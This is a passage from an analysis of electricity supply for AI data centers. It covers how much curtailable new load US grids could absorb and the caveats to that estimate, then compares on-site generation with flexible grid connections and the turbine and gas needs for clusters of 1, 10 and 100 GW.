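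| Limit on energy cut per year | New load, nationwide | New load, PJM | New load, Texas | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 6.5 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 10.0 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 14.7 GW | 2.5 hours |

A 0.25% limit equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. In practice, the cuts would be shallower and spread over more hours, because the new load could keep at least half its power in almost 90% of the affected hours.

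Even the 76 GW at the strictest limit is more than all the data-center growth in Berkeley Lab's reference case. Covering the 13 GW shortfall would take much less flexibility. The new data centers would have to cut their power use by a little under a quarter when the shortfall is greatest.

Batteries are much better suited to covering temporary cuts in grid power than to running a data center overnight. They typically last two to four hours at full output, longer than the average cut, so a site could keep its chips running on stored power while it drew less from the grid. A heat wave or winter storm could still cause a cut that outlasts the batteries.

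### What the 76 GW leaves out

Varun Sivaram, who founded a company that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use, called the study stunning. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, he took it to mean that roughly 100 GW could connect without new power plants or lines. Norris and colleagues explicitly warn against reading their results that way.

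Their calculation leaves out transmission limits. A region may have room for 13 GW in total while the lines near a particular site can carry only a few hundred megawatts more. They also did not model how long plants take to start up or change output. They call the result a first-order estimate.

The spare capacity also depends on planners being able to serve the peaks they plan for. PJM, which has the most spare capacity in the study, has since come up 6.8 GW short of its reliability target for 2028/29. If old plants close before new ones open, part of the 13.3 GW disappears. Factories, electric cars and data centers that don't reduce their power use would also draw on the same capacity.

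The fuel would be a large expense too. A load of 76 GW would use about 664 TWh a year, or 15% of US generation in 2025. Most of that would have to come from existing plants running more hours. In EIA's test of faster demand growth, an extra 94 TWh, about a seventh as much, raised wholesale power prices in Texas by 79%.

### Whether data centers will cut back

The cuts would cost an AI company little. At $10 to $12 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, losing 0.25% of the year's computing would cost $25 to $30 million per gigawatt, or about one day's revenue. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI companies now care more about speed and scale than about perfect uptime, so connecting to the grid sooner should be worth far more to them than the lost hours.

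The rules have been slower to change. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, utilities plan upgrades as if every user will draw full power at once, and nothing rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. Texas has gone furthest in changing its rules. Since 2022 its grid operator has let large users connect sooner if it can control their demand, and a 2025 state law lets it disconnect users above 75 MW during emergencies. PJM's similar plan stalled when FERC rejected most of it.

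Trials of flexible power use by data centers are at an early stage. Wood Mackenzie's *AI will need to embrace flexibility* described the first tests by utilities and technology companies in September 2025. The methods included pausing less urgent jobs, moving work to other sites and using batteries for short spikes. The paper cautioned that some claims went beyond what the industry had achieved. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be using power flexibly if it were easy. EPRI runs a joint program with power and technology companies to develop the approach further.

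Large training runs are a harder case than most computing because their chips must stay synchronized. A run spread over several regions would slow down whenever any region ran short of power, unless each site had batteries or generators to cover the shortfall.

### From 1 GW to 100 GW

The table shows what each remedy would require for one cluster. It assumes 35% spare generators, as in the 200 MW example, and uses Aschenbrenner's estimate of how much gas ordinary generators burn.

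| Requirement | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site generators, with spares | 1.35 GW | 13.5 GW | 135 GW |
| Number of 30 MW turbines | 45 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Gas per day (billion cubic feet) | 0.24 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Share of the 76 GW of flexible room | 1.3% | 13% | 132% |
| Share of PJM's 13.3 GW of flexible room | 8% | 75% | 752% |

On-site power has worked at 1 GW. xAI has more than 1 GW of it running, and other developers can do the same where they can get permits and gas. Flexible load should also work at this size on a grid with strong transmission lines nearby.

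A single 10 GW site would struggle both to generate its own power and to connect to the grid. Its generators would equal about half of all the equipment that on-site projects have permits for. Caterpillar's turbine subsidiary, which made xAI's 16 MW machines, has never produced more than 1.2 GW of turbines in a year. The Joule campus in Utah, one of the most ambitious off-grid projects, aims for 5.8 GW in 2029 and 12 GW in 2032, but it had no tenant in mid-2026. A grid connection would need at least two of the country's largest transmission lines, even if the cluster agreed to cut back its power use.

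Supplying 10 GW is far more practical if the load is split among ten or twenty linked sites. Each site could then use whatever is available locally, such as a flexible grid connection in one place and on-site gas in another. That spreads out the demand for pipelines and permits, but the gas-powered sites still compete for the same generators.

Turbine makers are expanding cautiously after two collapses in orders since 2000. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year, and Siemens Energy aims to go from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030. Together they would make over 50 GW a year for the whole world, more than double the roughly 20 GW a year that *Thoughts on the AI buildout* expected from the three largest makers. GE alone shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, so a faster expansion is possible. Blades are a tighter limit, because four Western companies make most of them for small turbines,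 large turbines and jet engines. Piston engines need far fewer of the special alloys used in blades, and fuel cells have no blades.

None of this makes a 100 GW cluster feasible by 2030. It would need 50% more generators than all 59 projects in Thomas's survey plan to install, or more room for flexible load than the entire country has at the 0.25% curtailment limit. Epoch AI, which is optimistic about power, wrote in 2024 that expanding supply beyond about 100 GW would take "unprecedented effort".
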